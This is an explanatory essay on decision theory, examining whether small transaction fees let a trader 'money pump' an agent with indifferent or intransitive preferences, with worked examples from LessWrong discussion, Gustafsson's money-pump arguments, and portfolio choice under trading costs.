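# Indifference, Small Fees and Money Pumps: When a Trading Cost Can Exploit an Agent

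## What is the question, and which ideas does it rest on?

An agent owns a paperclip and ranks a pen as equally good, so it does not mind whether it swaps one for the other. When a trader asks for a dollar to make the swap, the agent refuses. Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose, and its standard account is expected-utility theory. Defenders of this theory often warn people who depart from it that a clever trader could take their money through a series of swaps, each of which they were willing to make. Philosophers and economists call such a series a money pump. The agent's refusal seems to cast doubt on the warning, because if a small charge is enough to make the agent refuse, it is not obvious how the trader would collect any money.

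The example comes from the comments on *Money pumping*, a 2009 post by Stuart Armstrong on the discussion site LessWrong. Armstrong set out to prove that an agent is open to money pumps only to the extent that its preferences violate the four conditions, or axioms, behind expected-utility theory. He described a money pump as a series of trades that brings the agent back to where it started. The agent wants at least one of the trades and does not mind the rest. The trader can charge "a tiny amount" for a trade the agent wants, so the agent finishes strictly poorer than if it had never traded.

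One reader did not see how this could work. Someone might be indifferent between a red paperclip and a pen, the reader wrote, but would turn down the swap if it carried a $1 transaction cost. The reader asked whether the argument requires people to give up rational expectations about what a trade is worth, and at what point "these assumptions stop representing the real world."

The comment combines three questions that have different answers. The first is whether the agent contradicts its own view that the paperclip and the pen are equally good by refusing to pay. The second is whether a trader could get money out of the agent some other way, even if the refusal is consistent. The third, which the reader asks at the end, is whether people, firms or any other agents one could actually meet have the kind of preferences the theory assumes.

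The refusal is consistent with expected-utility theory, which requires it if the agent values its dollar. A trader can still take money from an agent with ties in its preferences, but only if those preferences violate one of the axioms. In the simplest case, the trader offers the tied swap for free and charges for a different trade that the agent strictly prefers to make. The theory is least secure as a description of people when differences are too small to notice or goods are hard to compare, and only evidence can settle how much money, if any, people lose as a result.

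### Preference, utility and fees

A customer at a lunch counter likes a sandwich better than a plain roll, so she has a strict preference for the sandwich. She is indifferent between the sandwich and a bowl of soup, which means she ranks them as equally good. Saying she is indifferent is a stronger claim than saying she can't decide. It means she has compared the two and found them equal, and in the standard theory any improvement to one, however small, would make her prefer it. If the soup comes with a free biscuit, and she likes biscuits, she now prefers the soup.

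Utilities are numbers, not sums of money, that record such a ranking. In this example, the sandwich and the soup each have a utility of 10, and the roll has a utility of 4. The scale is arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the counter also sells a closed bag that is equally likely to hold a sandwich or a roll. Its expected utility is the average of the two utilities weighted by their probabilities, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A customer who follows expected-utility theory therefore ranks the bag below the soup and above the roll.

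Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book that defends the axioms one after another, gives the general form. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent conforms to expected-utility theory if there is some function u, which assigns a number to every outcome o, such that the agent ranks prospect X at least as high as prospect Y exactly when

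Σ pX(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ pY(o) · u(o),

where pX(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X. The phrase "everything the agent cares about" matters for the paperclip. "A pen" and "a pen, and one dollar less in the wallet" are different outcomes, and an agent that cares about dollars has no reason to give them the same utility.

A fee is a small amount, of money or of anything else the agent values, that it gives up to make a trade. If the lunch counter charges 50 cents to exchange soup for a sandwich, a customer who pays gets a sandwich minus 50 cents. Gustafsson calls this a souring of the sandwich, meaning an option just like the sandwich except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. If A is the sandwich, A− is the soured version. If the 50 cents is worth 0.2 to her on the scale above, A− has a utility of 9.8, and she keeps her soup. A bonus, like the biscuit, has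 the opposite effect. For an agent that does not care about money, a payment is not a souring, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in such an agent giving its money away.

### The four axioms

The customer's utilities above are made up. For a real agent somebody has to show that numbers of this kind exist, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did so in the 1940s by way of conditions on preferences alone. Demski, in a reference entry on their theorem, lists four:

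- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if two gambles differ only in that one offers A where the other offers B, with the same probability, then the agent ranks the gambles as it ranks A and B.

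Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. Transitivity applies to ties as well as to strict preferences, so a customer who finds soup and a sandwich equally good, and a sandwich and a salad equally good, must also find soup and a salad equally good. Continuity is the most technical of the four axioms. A commenter on Armstrong's post said that it rules out little besides agents who care about one thing first and use another only to break ties.

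Independence is the axiom people most often break, and Gustafsson gives an example. Someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she risks getting nothing either way. But each option in the second pair is just a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. No assignment of utilities to the prizes can produce both preferences.

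The textbook chapter *Risk* includes a fifth axiom, Reduction, which requires an agent to treat a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall chances. Gustafsson makes this a background assumption. An agent meets all these conditions if and only if it ranks gambles by expected utility.

Armstrong connects the axioms to two kinds of money pump. A strong money pump returns the agent to the holdings it started with, so the trader can repeat it immediately until the agent runs out of cash or changes its preferences. A weak one leaves the agent where it would have been without any trading, but a lottery has paid out along the way, so the trader collects only once for each set-up. Assuming consistency, completeness and continuity, Armstrong argued that an agent is immune to strong money pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. Given transitivity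 too, it is immune to weak ones if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. (He conceded that an agent without independent preferences could foresee the pump and act as if it had them.) Swapping a paperclip for a pen involves no lottery, so transitivity is the relevant axiom there.

### Three contracts, round and round

The simplest money pump uses an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson sets his version in 1955, when Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first such example, which they credited to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" followed ten years later. A candidate for a university post holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because A carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she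 prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige for her.

The dean hints that a small payment might help. She pays him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is already offering her C again.

No utility function can represent this candidate's preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) larger than itself. The dean can charge for every swap because each of the candidate's preferences is strict, and someone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. Gustafsson states this as an explicit premise that if the candidate prefers A to B, there is some souring A−, perhaps only a penny worse than A, that she still prefers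 to B. The $20 fee must be smaller than that margin, so if she valued A only $10 more than B, the dean would have to charge less than $10.

As Gustafsson and *Risk* both point out, the story as told is flawed because the candidate treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead she knows that the dean will make these three offers in this order and that any refusal ends the dealing. She can then reason backwards. At the third offer she would pay to exchange B for A, so accepting the second offer would mean giving up C and finishing with A, $60 down. She likes C better than A, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means finishing with C at a cost of $20, which she prefers to keeping A. She accepts it, and the pump stops after that one payment.

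Gustafsson fixes this by changing the offers. This time the dean first asks her to pay to keep A, which amounts to trading A for A−. If she declines, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if she declines that as well, A for C. She again reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A− and B, and because the payment is small, she still prefers A−. So she pays for a contract she already had, even though she foresaw every step. Declining all three offers would have let her keep A without paying, but she can predict from her preferences that she would not decline all three.

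The loss in a money pump must come from what the agent wants, not from her mistaken beliefs. As one of Armstrong's commenters observed, a broker who profits from a client's ignorance is therefore not running a money pump. For the same reason, Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. A lopsided trade is not enough either. Readers of the post also discussed Kyle MacDonald, who in 2005 and 2006 went from one red paperclip to a house in fourteen trades. Some of his trading partners gave up far more than they got at market prices, but they may have valued the publicity, and nobody led them back to their starting point at a loss.

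A money-pump argument also does not depend on any such deans existing. Gustafsson uses it to test preferences. If there is even one possible situation, however unlikely, in which they would make an informed agent pay for what it could have kept for free, something is wrong with them. The question about exploitation is therefore separate from the question about real agents. Armstrong's post sounds more practical (he wrote that alternative decision theories are "bad for your wealth"), but in the comments he allowed that people do abandon the axioms and are "only moderately exploited". He also cautioned against applying his results blindly to the real world.

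This does not yet answer the reader with the paperclip, because the candidate has no ties in her ranking of the contracts. Each of the dean's fees depends on her preferring one contract to another by some margin, and between the paperclip and the pen that margin is zero. The same pump would not work with a tie in the circle either. If the candidate were indifferent between A and C, while still preferring A to B and B to C, she would have no particular reason to take C at the dean's last offer, and the backward reasoning that made her pay could not start. Gustafsson acknowledges this and gives separate arguments for preferences of this kind. Armstrong's definition does allow trades that the agent merely does not mind, and he remarked that much of the complexity of his post comes from the difference between "at least as good as" and "better than".

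## Does a fee change what the goods are worth to the agent?

The reader with the paperclip wrote that once the swap cost $1, "I would no longer be indifferent about the trade." The reader is right, because the choice is now between keeping the paperclip and having the pen but a dollar less. This doesn't require any change in how much the reader values the pen or the paperclip.

Write u(good, money) for the utility of owning a good and having a certain amount of money, and let w be the money the agent has now. Its indifference means that u(paperclip, w) = u(pen, w). If it would always rather have more money than less, then for every fee c above zero

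u(pen, w − c) < u(pen, w) = u(paperclip, w).

The left-hand side is what the agent gets if it pays for the swap, and the right-hand side is what it keeps if it refuses. The agent should therefore refuse, whether the fee is a dollar or a hundredth of a cent. The fee does not change the value of the pen itself, u(pen, w). The argument relies only on the tie and the assumption that more money is better.

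The same agent would refuse to pay for the opposite swap. If it owned the pen, paying to exchange it for the paperclip would leave it with u(paperclip, w − c), which is less than u(pen, w). Both refusals fit a single ranking of four outcomes. If the agent has $50 and the fee is $1, a paperclip with $50 and a pen with $50 are tied at the top, and the two outcomes with $49 are below them. Each time it refuses, the agent keeps one of the two best outcomes. Someone who overlooked the fee might wrongly conclude that the agent prefers each item to the other.

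The two refusals show only that the goods are worth within a dollar of each other to the agent, not that it is indifferent between them. An agent that values the pen 40 cents more than the paperclip would also refuse both swaps at a dollar, because it would be paying $1 for a 40-cent improvement in one swap and paying to make itself worse off in the other. To find out whether the agent values the goods equally, an observer would have to try smaller and smaller fees.

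### A fee on a gamble

Suppose an agent has $10, and a trader offers to exchange it for a 50% chance of $20. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning every extra dollar adds the same amount to its utility, so it ranks gambles by their average payout. This gamble pays 0.5 × $20 = $10 on average, so the agent is indifferent between trading and keeping its $10.

Then the trader adds a $1 fee, payable whether the agent wins or loses. The agent would now finish with $19 if it won and −$1 if it lost, which averages 0.5 × $19 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $9. The gamble itself is still worth $10, but paying $11 for it is worth −$1 overall, so the agent turns the deal down.

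If the chance of winning rises to 55%, the gamble is worth $11 and the agent is indifferent to the deal. With a chance p of winning and a fee of c dollars, the agent accepts if 20p − c is more than 10, so each extra dollar of fee raises the chance it requires by five percentage points. An agent that already held the gamble would pay a dollar to exchange it for a certain $10 only if the chance of winning were below 45%. Between 45% and 55%, the agent keeps whichever of the two it has. At 52%, for instance, it strictly prefers the gamble, but only by 40 cents, which is less than the $1 fee.

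For an agent that dislikes risk, the tie would come at some chance above 50%. The fee would not simply reduce the gamble's value by the same amount, because losing a dollar matters more to such an agent when it has less money. One would still subtract the fee from every possible outcome first and then average the utilities.

### When is a small improvement worth a fee?

An agent can often choose how much of a good to hold, and a fee then affects its behaviour more than one might guess. For example, a café owner might do best with 5 kilos of coffee beans in stock, because with less she sometimes runs out and with more the beans go stale. She can buy beans from a wholesaler or sell them back at the same price, but she pays the same handling fee for each transaction, whatever its size.

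Close to the best amount, small errors hardly matter. If an extra 10 grams brought her a noticeable gain, then 5 kilos would not have been the best amount to begin with. The further she is from it, the more each additional gram costs her. The simplest formula with this shape is a loss of (k/2)x² dollars for being x kilos away, where the number k measures how quickly the loss grows. Paying a fee of c dollars to get back to 5 kilos is worthwhile only if

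(k/2)x² > c, or in other words x > √(2c/k).

Economists use the term "inaction range" for the holdings from which a trade would gain the agent less than it costs.

With k = 2, being a kilo out costs her $1 and being 100 grams out costs her 1 cent. A 1-cent fee therefore gives an inaction range of 0.1 kilos on either side of the best amount. If the fee falls to a hundredth of a cent, the range narrows to 0.01 kilos on either side, so a fee a hundred times smaller makes the range only ten times narrower. The range disappears only when the fee is zero. The effect on her welfare is much more modest, since she can always pay the fee and return to the best amount, so her loss can never be more than the fee.

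The café owner is not indifferent between the holdings in her inaction range. She strictly prefers 5 kilos to 5.05, and she would correct the difference if it cost nothing. Mistaking her inaction for indifference can make her preferences look intransitive. Suppose the fee is 1 cent and she has 5.12 kilos. Moving to 5.08 would save her 0.8 cents, so she does not pay the fee. If she had 5.08, moving to 5 would save her 0.64 cents, and she would not pay it then either. But moving from 5.12 to 5 saves her 1.44 cents, so she does pay. An observer who took the two refusals as ties would think she had violated transitivity, although her ranking of the three holdings is consistent. Nobody could use this pattern to pump money out of her. Every trade she accepts raises her utility after the fee, so no series of such trades can bring her back to the same stock of beans with less cash.

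### Investors who pay every time they trade

The café owner had to decide only once, but an investor faces a similar decision repeatedly, because price changes keep moving her away from the holding she wants. Economists' detailed studies of this problem show how much the inaction range matters when real money is involved.

Robert Merton solved the version without trading costs around 1970. In the simplest case, the investor divides her wealth between a safe asset and a stock. The stock's average return and volatility stay constant, and so does her attitude to risking a given percentage of her wealth. She should then keep a constant share of her wealth in the stock,

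π = μ/(γσ²),

where μ is the stock's average return over and above the safe one, σ is its volatility, and γ measures how much she dislikes risk. Stock prices in the model move at every instant, so to keep the share exactly at π she would have to trade at every instant as well. As Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe (2012), in *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs*, point out, this would mean an infinite volume of trade in any period. With even a tiny charge on each dollar traded, such a strategy would be ruinous.

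Their survey credits Magill and Constantinides (1976) with the first work on the version that includes costs. The investor should trade only when the share in stock reaches the edge of a certain range around π, called the no-trade region. Davis and Norman gave a rigorous proof and a numerical solution in 1990 for an investor who lives off her portfolio indefinitely, and Shreve and Soner removed some of their restrictions in 1994. Shreve and Soner, and Rogers in 2004, also studied how the width of the region and the investor's loss vary with the cost when it is small.

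The width is proportional to the cube root of the cost. Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, give an informal argument for this. Let Δ be the width of the range and λ the cost per dollar traded. Holding the wrong share costs the investor something proportional to Δ², for the same reason as with the coffee beans. But a narrow range also means that she reaches the edges more often, and the amount of trading she needs to stay inside it is proportional to 1/Δ. Her total loss is therefore

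C₁Δ² + C₂λ/Δ,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the market and on her attitude to risk. The loss is smallest when Δ³ = C₂λ/(2C₁). The best width therefore grows with λ^(1/3), and the loss at that width grows with λ^(2/3).

At the best width, the formula's second term is exactly twice as large as the first, so two thirds of the investor's loss is trading costs and one third comes from not having quite the right share in stock. *The General Structure of Optimal Investment and Consumption with Small Transaction Costs* (2013) credits Rogers with observing that the loss has these two parts, and derives the same proportions for a much wider class of models. It also applies the result to a small tax on financial trades: the government would receive only two thirds of what the tax costs investors, and the remaining third would benefit nobody.

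The primer's parameters, which come from a long series of stock-market data, are an average return 4.1 percentage points above the safe rate, a volatility of 15.1% a year, and a risk aversion of 3. Without trading costs, the investor would keep about 60% of her wealth in the stock. If she pays 1% on every purchase and sale, the formula that Muhle-Karbe and colleagues derive for this case implies that she won't trade while the share stays within about 6.6 percentage points of that level, from roughly 53% to 67%. If she starts at 60% and the safe asset keeps its value, the stock would have to rise by about a third before she sold any of it, or fall by about a quarter before she bought more.

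Her loss is small by comparison, equivalent to lowering a guaranteed annual return by about 0.015 percentage points, or $15 a year on a $100,000 portfolio. If the cost were a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, her range would still extend about 1.4 points on either side, and she would lose about 70 cents a year. These figures are approximations for small costs and describe what an ideal investor should do, not what investors actually do.

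With a fixed fee per trade, the range shrinks even more slowly as the fee falls. The investor has no reason to make small trades, so when she reaches an edge she goes all the way back to her target, whereas with a proportional cost she trades only enough to stay inside the range. *Asymptotics for Fixed Transaction Costs* (2013) gives a similar argument for the size of the range. A randomly moving share takes time proportional to Δ² to move a distance Δ from the target to the edge, so the number of trades is proportional to 1/Δ². Balancing the fees for these trades against the loss from holding the wrong share, which is proportional to Δ², gives a width that grows with the fourth root of the fee and a total loss that grows with its square root.

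All these results depend on small errors being almost harmless, which is not always true. *Portfolio Selection with Small Transaction Costs and Binding Portfolio Constraints* (2012) considers an investor who cannot hold the share she would like, for example because she may not borrow. Her best permitted holding is then at the limit, and each small step away from the limit takes her further from what she wants and makes her worse off by roughly the same amount. When transaction costs are small, her inaction range is therefore narrower and her loss larger than an unconstrained investor's.

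| Situation | Width of the range grows with | Loss grows with | Effect on the width of a cost 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, fixed fee | square root of the fee | never more than the fee | 10 times narrower |
| Repeated trading, proportional cost | cube root of the cost | cost to the power 2/3 | 4.6 times narrower |
| Repeated trading, fixed fee | fourth root of the fee | square root of the fee | 3.2 times narrower |
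| Repeated trading, proportional cost, binding constraint | square root of the cost | square root of the cost | 10 times narrower |

Losses from trading costs are also larger when the stock's expected return changes over time, because investors then want to move in and out of the stock to take advantage of good periods, and waiting hurts them more. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues find that these losses are substantially larger than in a market with the same average return but no such changes.

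In the basic model, a small proportional cost creates a range around the 60% target but, to a first approximation, leaves the target where it was. If the investor also spends out of her savings, the whole range shifts down slightly. She pays trading costs from the safe account, so she is willing to let the share in stock fall a little further before she buys more.

Fees can, however, affect what a good is worth to someone who expects to sell it again. If an agent plans to resell the pen next week and will have to pay a dollar to do so, the pen is worth less to it now. Investors expect to resell almost everything they buy, so they should want a higher return from an asset that is expensive to trade. In *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs*, Constantinides (1986) found that trading costs have only a second-order effect on this extra return, because investors respond by trading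 far less often and in smaller amounts, and because they lose little utility from holding slightly the wrong portfolio.

An investor who follows these rules pays each fee for a reduction in risk, or a chance of a higher return, that is worth more to her than the fee. She may still look like the victim of a money pump, because she sells some stock after a rise, buys it back after a fall, and could end up with as many shares as she started with after paying her broker twice. But prices changed between the trades, and she could not have kept her wealth properly divided without paying fees.

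### What if any exchange might go wrong?

A commenter on *Money pumping* described a more cautious way of trading. For many pairs of goods, the commenter would refuse to trade either one for the other. The commenter first called such goods incomparable, but then suggested that it might be better to think of every exchange as having a hidden cost, made up of the effort of working out one's preferences precisely enough and the risk of ending up with neither object. The new object's utility therefore had to be, say, 10% higher than the old one's. Would this policy be open to a money pump?

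Since the scale of utilities is arbitrary, "10% higher" only makes sense if one first decides what counts as zero. The natural choice here is ending up with neither object. If an exchange fails with probability q, it is worth making when

(1 − q) · u(B) > u(A).

A required gain of 10% corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If one exchange in ten failed, the commenter would have to ask for a gain of about 11%. For example, if A is worth $10 and B is worth $11, a 1-in-11 chance of losing everything makes the exchange worth $10 on average. The agent is then indifferent, just as it would be if the exchange were certain to succeed but had a $1 fee.

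Someone replied to the commenter that nobody could pump money out of an agent with this policy, but that the agent would pass up some certain gains. Loss aversion aside, they added, this is as bad as accepting certain losses. But if the commenter really believes that exchanges often fail, the policy doesn't violate any of the axioms, because the caution is all in the probability estimate and expected-utility theory allows cautious estimates.

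This seems right, but it makes it hard to defend a flat 10% rule for every exchange. Someone who swaps trinkets with strangers by post might well lose one in eleven of them. For a $300,000 house, the rule would require a gain of $30,000, which would make sense only if about one house exchange in eleven left the owner with neither house. Owners who know that the risk is much lower and still insist on the 10% are turning down options they rank higher than what they have. The risk of failure cannot justify all of the reluctance to trade that people often show even when trading is free.

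Another reply was that the commenter would be vulnerable after all if the estimate was wrong. Suppose the commenter holds a contract that will cost $10 on average, and a trader offers to replace it with one that will cost $10.50. If the commenter believes there is a 1-in-11 chance that the exchange will fail and leave them with neither contract, they will expect to lose only $10.50 × 10/11, or about $9.55, and will accept. If exchanges never fail, the trader can repeat the offer with a contract that costs 5% more each time. After ten rounds, the commenter holds a contract that will cost about $16.29.

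The commenter might not notice the mistake for a while. If the 1-in-11 estimate were correct, ten exchanges in a row would succeed about 39% of the time, so ten successes are little reason to revise it. Fifty successes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. A commenter who learned from experience would therefore eventually stop accepting these contracts, but possibly only after a considerable loss.

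The same reply suggested selling the commenter insurance against failure for a hundred trades at once. Suppose each trade exchanges an object worth $10 for one worth $11, but the supposed risk makes none of the trades look worthwhile to the commenter. A policy covering every failure would appear to add $1 to the value of each trade, so the commenter would pay up to $100 for it. If no trade fails, the insurer never pays out and can keep almost the entire gain from trades the commenter could have made without insurance.

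This kind of exploitation is "not technically a money pump", as acknowledged in the reply. Like the broker with the ignorant client, the insurer profits from the buyer's false belief, not their preferences. If exchanges really did fail one time in eleven, the policy would be fairly priced.

Even when an agent's beliefs are accurate, it can be unclear whether a payment is a loss. Armstrong discussed someone who pays to be rid of uncertainty because it makes them nervous. One could say that the seller is pumping this person for money, or providing a service by removing the worry. He wrote that most people see it as a service at the time and feel exploited afterwards. Another reader pointed out that this service is insurance, and that customers can have good reason to buy it in advance even if they usually wish afterwards that they had not.

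## Where in a chain of trades can a fee be taken?

Another commenter on *Money pumping* replied to the reader who would not pay a dollar to swap a paperclip for a pen, saying that the trader can instead charge for a different trade in the series, one that the agent wants to make. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a pen and a paperclip, and between a paperclip and a penny, but would happily give up a penny for a pen. It would still happily buy the pen if the price were slightly higher, say by two cents. The trader sells the agent the pen at the higher price, then gives it a paperclip for the pen, and then a penny for the paperclip.

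Counting the penny separately from the agent's other cash, a dollar, makes the payments easier to track. Suppose the agent would trade the penny plus up to 4 cents for the pen, and the trader asks for the penny plus 2 cents.

| Trade | Good the agent now has | Cash | Why it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | penny | $1.00 | |
| Penny and 2 cents for the pen | pen | $0.98 | It strictly prefers the pen, by more than 2 cents |
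| Pen for the paperclip | paperclip | $0.98 | It is indifferent |
| Paperclip for the penny | penny | $0.98 | It is indifferent |

The agent has its penny back and is 2 cents poorer. (If the commenter meant 2 cents to be the whole price of the pen, the agent loses only one cent, because it gets a penny back at the end.) The trader can then start again, and if the agent's preferences stay the same, the agent will lose its whole dollar in 50 rounds. Those preferences permit the two free swaps but don't require them.

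The trader makes all the money on the first trade. The agent would refuse to pay even a cent for either of the other two, just as the reader refused to pay a dollar. It would also refuse to pay an extra dollar for the pen, which it values only 4 cents more than the penny. So the agent can refuse every dollar fee and still lose its money 2 cents at a time. The trader can never make more than 4 cents in a round, because that is the most the agent would pay for the one trade it wants.

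The reader found this much clearer and asked whether the trader was engaging in arbitrage "by taking advantage of my transitive preferences". Arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices for the same thing, is a good description, but the trader exploits preferences that are not transitive. The agent ranks the penny at least as high as the paperclip, and the paperclip at least as high as the pen. If its preferences were transitive, it would also rank the penny at least as high as the pen, but it strictly prefers the pen.

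### Why an agent with a utility function is safe

Suppose another agent is also indifferent between the pen and the paperclip and also values the pen 4 cents more than the penny, but has a utility function. It must then value the paperclip 4 cents more than the penny. The trader can sell it the pen for the penny plus 2 cents, then swap the pen for the paperclip, but the agent won't trade the paperclip for the penny unless the trader adds at least 4 cents. The trader therefore loses at least 2 cents by completing the cycle.

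The same thing happens with any goods and any number of trades. Let the agent start with good g₀ and an amount of money w. In the first trade it pays a fee f₁ and receives g₁, in the second it pays f₂ and receives g₂, and so on. A bonus counts as a negative fee. The agent accepts a trade only if the trade does not lower its utility, so

u(g₀, w) ≤ u(g₁, w − f₁) ≤ u(g₂, w − f₁ − f₂) ≤ …

If the series ends with the good it started with, and the fees minus the bonuses add up to F, the two ends of the chain give

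u(g₀, w − F) ≥ u(g₀, w).

An agent that prefers more money to less can satisfy this only if F is zero or negative. It may pay fees along the way, but the trader must have returned them all by the time the agent has its original good back.

The proof works even for an agent that never thinks beyond the current offer. An agent that looks ahead might accept a trade that temporarily lowers its utility, as a shopkeeper does when she buys stock to resell. But as long as it can refuse offers and keep what it has, it will not choose a plan that it expects to leave it worse off than refusing them all. The goods can also be lottery tickets, with u as expected utility, provided no ticket pays out before the trading ends.

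The chain of inequalities needs a last trade. Gustafsson discusses a trader who makes infinitely many offers, each of which would leave the agent with more money if the agent stopped there. If the agent never stops, it must return everything and pay a penalty, so it ends up poorer even though its utility does not fall at any step. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight cannot be required to accept every offer, since it would then know that accepting the first one leads to a loss. He only sketches what the agent should do instead, and concedes that it will have to forgo some sure gain. No actual trader can make infinitely many offers, so this case does not weaken the result for a series like the one with the pen.

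### Strong pumps and weak pumps

Armstrong proved the result for strong pumps without using utilities. A strong pump requires a circle of options in which the agent ranks each option at least as high as the next, and at least one strictly higher than the next. Transitive preferences cannot form such a circle.

He also claimed the converse, that an agent that can compare all its options is open to a strong pump if its preferences are not transitive. Suppose the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but does not rank A at least as high as C. Since it can compare A and C, it must strictly prefer C to A. The trader can charge it a fee for exchanging A for C, and then exchange C for B and B for A without a fee. These are the trades in the table, with the penny as A, the paperclip as B and the pen as C.

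One commenter, citing work by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, objected that an agent with circular preferences might be able to avoid being pumped. The commenter said there may be a lottery over A, B and C to which the agent prefers none of the three options and no other lottery over them. The agent could choose that lottery and keep it. Armstrong replied that he could still pump the agent if he were the only trader and offered only A, B and C, but he admitted that these conditions are restrictive.

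A weak pump exploits a failure of independence. Gustafsson's gambler, for example, prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but reverses her choice if she has only a two-in-three chance of getting either. Suppose she owns a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning $1 million in a draw. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the prize with an even chance of $3 million. She prefers the resulting one-in-three chance of $3 million to her original ticket, so she pays a small fee for the change. If the ticket loses, she gets nothing, as she would have without the trade. If it wins, she has an even chance of $3 million, and the trader offers to swap it back for the certain $1 million. She accepts, and might pay a second fee.

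Either way, she ends up with what her original ticket would have brought her, minus the fees. The trader cannot repeat the scheme, as he can with the pen, because the draw is over and she would need another ticket. One commenter pointed out that Armstrong assumes her preferences stay the same after the draw. If winning the draw made her prefer to keep the even chance of $3 million, she would refuse the second exchange, and the pump would fail.

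### Is a strict preference always worth a fee?

The scheme relies on Gustafsson's premise that an agent will pay some fee to satisfy any strict preference, so an agent can't escape by preferring not to pay for anything. In a footnote, Gustafsson addresses the worry that some things come only in whole units. If the smallest coin is a cent and the agent values the pen only half a cent more than the penny, the agent will refuse even a one-cent fee. He suggests charging the fee with some probability instead. A one-in-ten chance of having to pay a cent is equivalent to a fee of about a tenth of a cent, which the agent would accept. The trader may collect nothing in a given round, but he doesn't risk a loss.

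Another LessWrong post, *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, challenges this repair. It describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but so slightly that no possible fee is small enough for it to accept. The trader could ask it to pay a dollar only if some very unlikely event happens, but he would need a physical way to produce an event with the right probability. The post gives the example of one divided by Graham's number, a probability so small that nobody could flip enough coins to produce it.

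A commenter thought a cheap lottery ticket would be enough for practical purposes, with the agent paying a dollar only if the ticket won. The reply was that one in a billion is "measly", and that only the agent's own preferences determine how small a fee has to be. This is true, but coin flips can make the chance of paying much smaller. If the agent pays a dollar only when a coin lands heads 30 times in a row, the chance is about one in a billion. With 100 flips, which take a couple of minutes, it is less than one in 10³⁰. Only an agent with extraordinarily slight preferences would refuse such a small fee.

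But such a small fee would hardly be worth collecting. The trader would need around 10³⁰ trades before he could expect to receive a dollar. The author concludes that the agent is "almost indistinguishable" from one that is indifferent between all three options, and that axioms can be violated "only when it doesn't matter". Unlike an indifferent agent, though, this one would gladly trade round the circle as often as anyone liked if trading were free.

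The author adds that the agent might also violate the continuity axiom. It could care about money first and consider the goods only when the amounts of money are equal. It would then strictly prefer A to B but refuse even the smallest chance of paying a fee for A. If its preferences among the goods were cyclic, it would be irrational by the standard of transitivity, but no trader could profit from it. An argument based only on the loss of money therefore does not cover this agent. The pen example is unaffected, because the commenter who proposed it assumed that the agent would pay the extra 2 cents.

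### What if the trader announces every trade?

The reader with the paperclip also had a second objection, that the scheme might be possible, but not "if you described all the trades to me beforehand", so the trader presumably had to withhold some information. The philosopher Frederic Schick had made a similar objection in 1986. He argued that someone who sees that a trader is pumping her can refuse further deals and "need not act as if [she] wore blinders" (quoted in Dougherty 2014, *A Deluxe Money Pump*).

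For the three trades in the table, the reader is right. Suppose the agent knows its own preferences and all three trades in advance, and works backwards from the last one. If it had the paperclip, it might or might not swap it for the penny, since it is indifferent between them. Trading the pen for the paperclip would therefore bring no gain and might leave it with the penny, which it likes less than the pen, so it does better to keep the pen. The first trade then amounts to buying a pen for a penny and 2 cents, which the agent wants to do. It buys the pen, keeps it, and has no reason to regret the purchase.

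This way of working backwards, called backward induction, also stopped the dean's original scheme after one payment. The dean got round it by asking the candidate to pay before he made his other offers. Gustafsson calls this arrangement the Upfront Money Pump, and every preference it uses has to be strict. The trader can arrange this for the agent with the pen by adding a few cents to the other goods:

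- It prefers the pen to the penny with 2 cents added, because it values the pen 4 cents more than the penny.
- It prefers the penny with 2 cents to the paperclip with 1 cent, because the penny and the paperclip are equally good and the first package has a cent more.
- It prefers the paperclip with 1 cent to the pen, because the paperclip and the pen are equally good and the cent breaks the tie.

Now suppose the agent owns the pen. The trader tells it that he will make up to three offers and that accepting any of them ends the dealing. First, the agent can pay him 1 cent and keep the pen. If it declines, he will offer the penny and 2 cents for the pen. If it declines that too, he will offer the paperclip and 1 cent for the pen. If it declines all three offers, it keeps the pen for free.

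At the last offer, the agent would take the paperclip and 1 cent, which it prefers to the pen. At the second offer, it would therefore choose between the penny with 2 cents and the paperclip with 1 cent, and it would take the penny with 2 cents. Its choice at the first offer is then between the pen minus 1 cent and the penny plus 2 cents. Choosing the pen costs it 3 cents, the 1 it pays and the 2 it forgoes, but the pen is worth 4 cents more to it than the penny, so it pays. The trader has hidden nothing, yet the agent has paid for a pen it could have kept by refusing all three offers.

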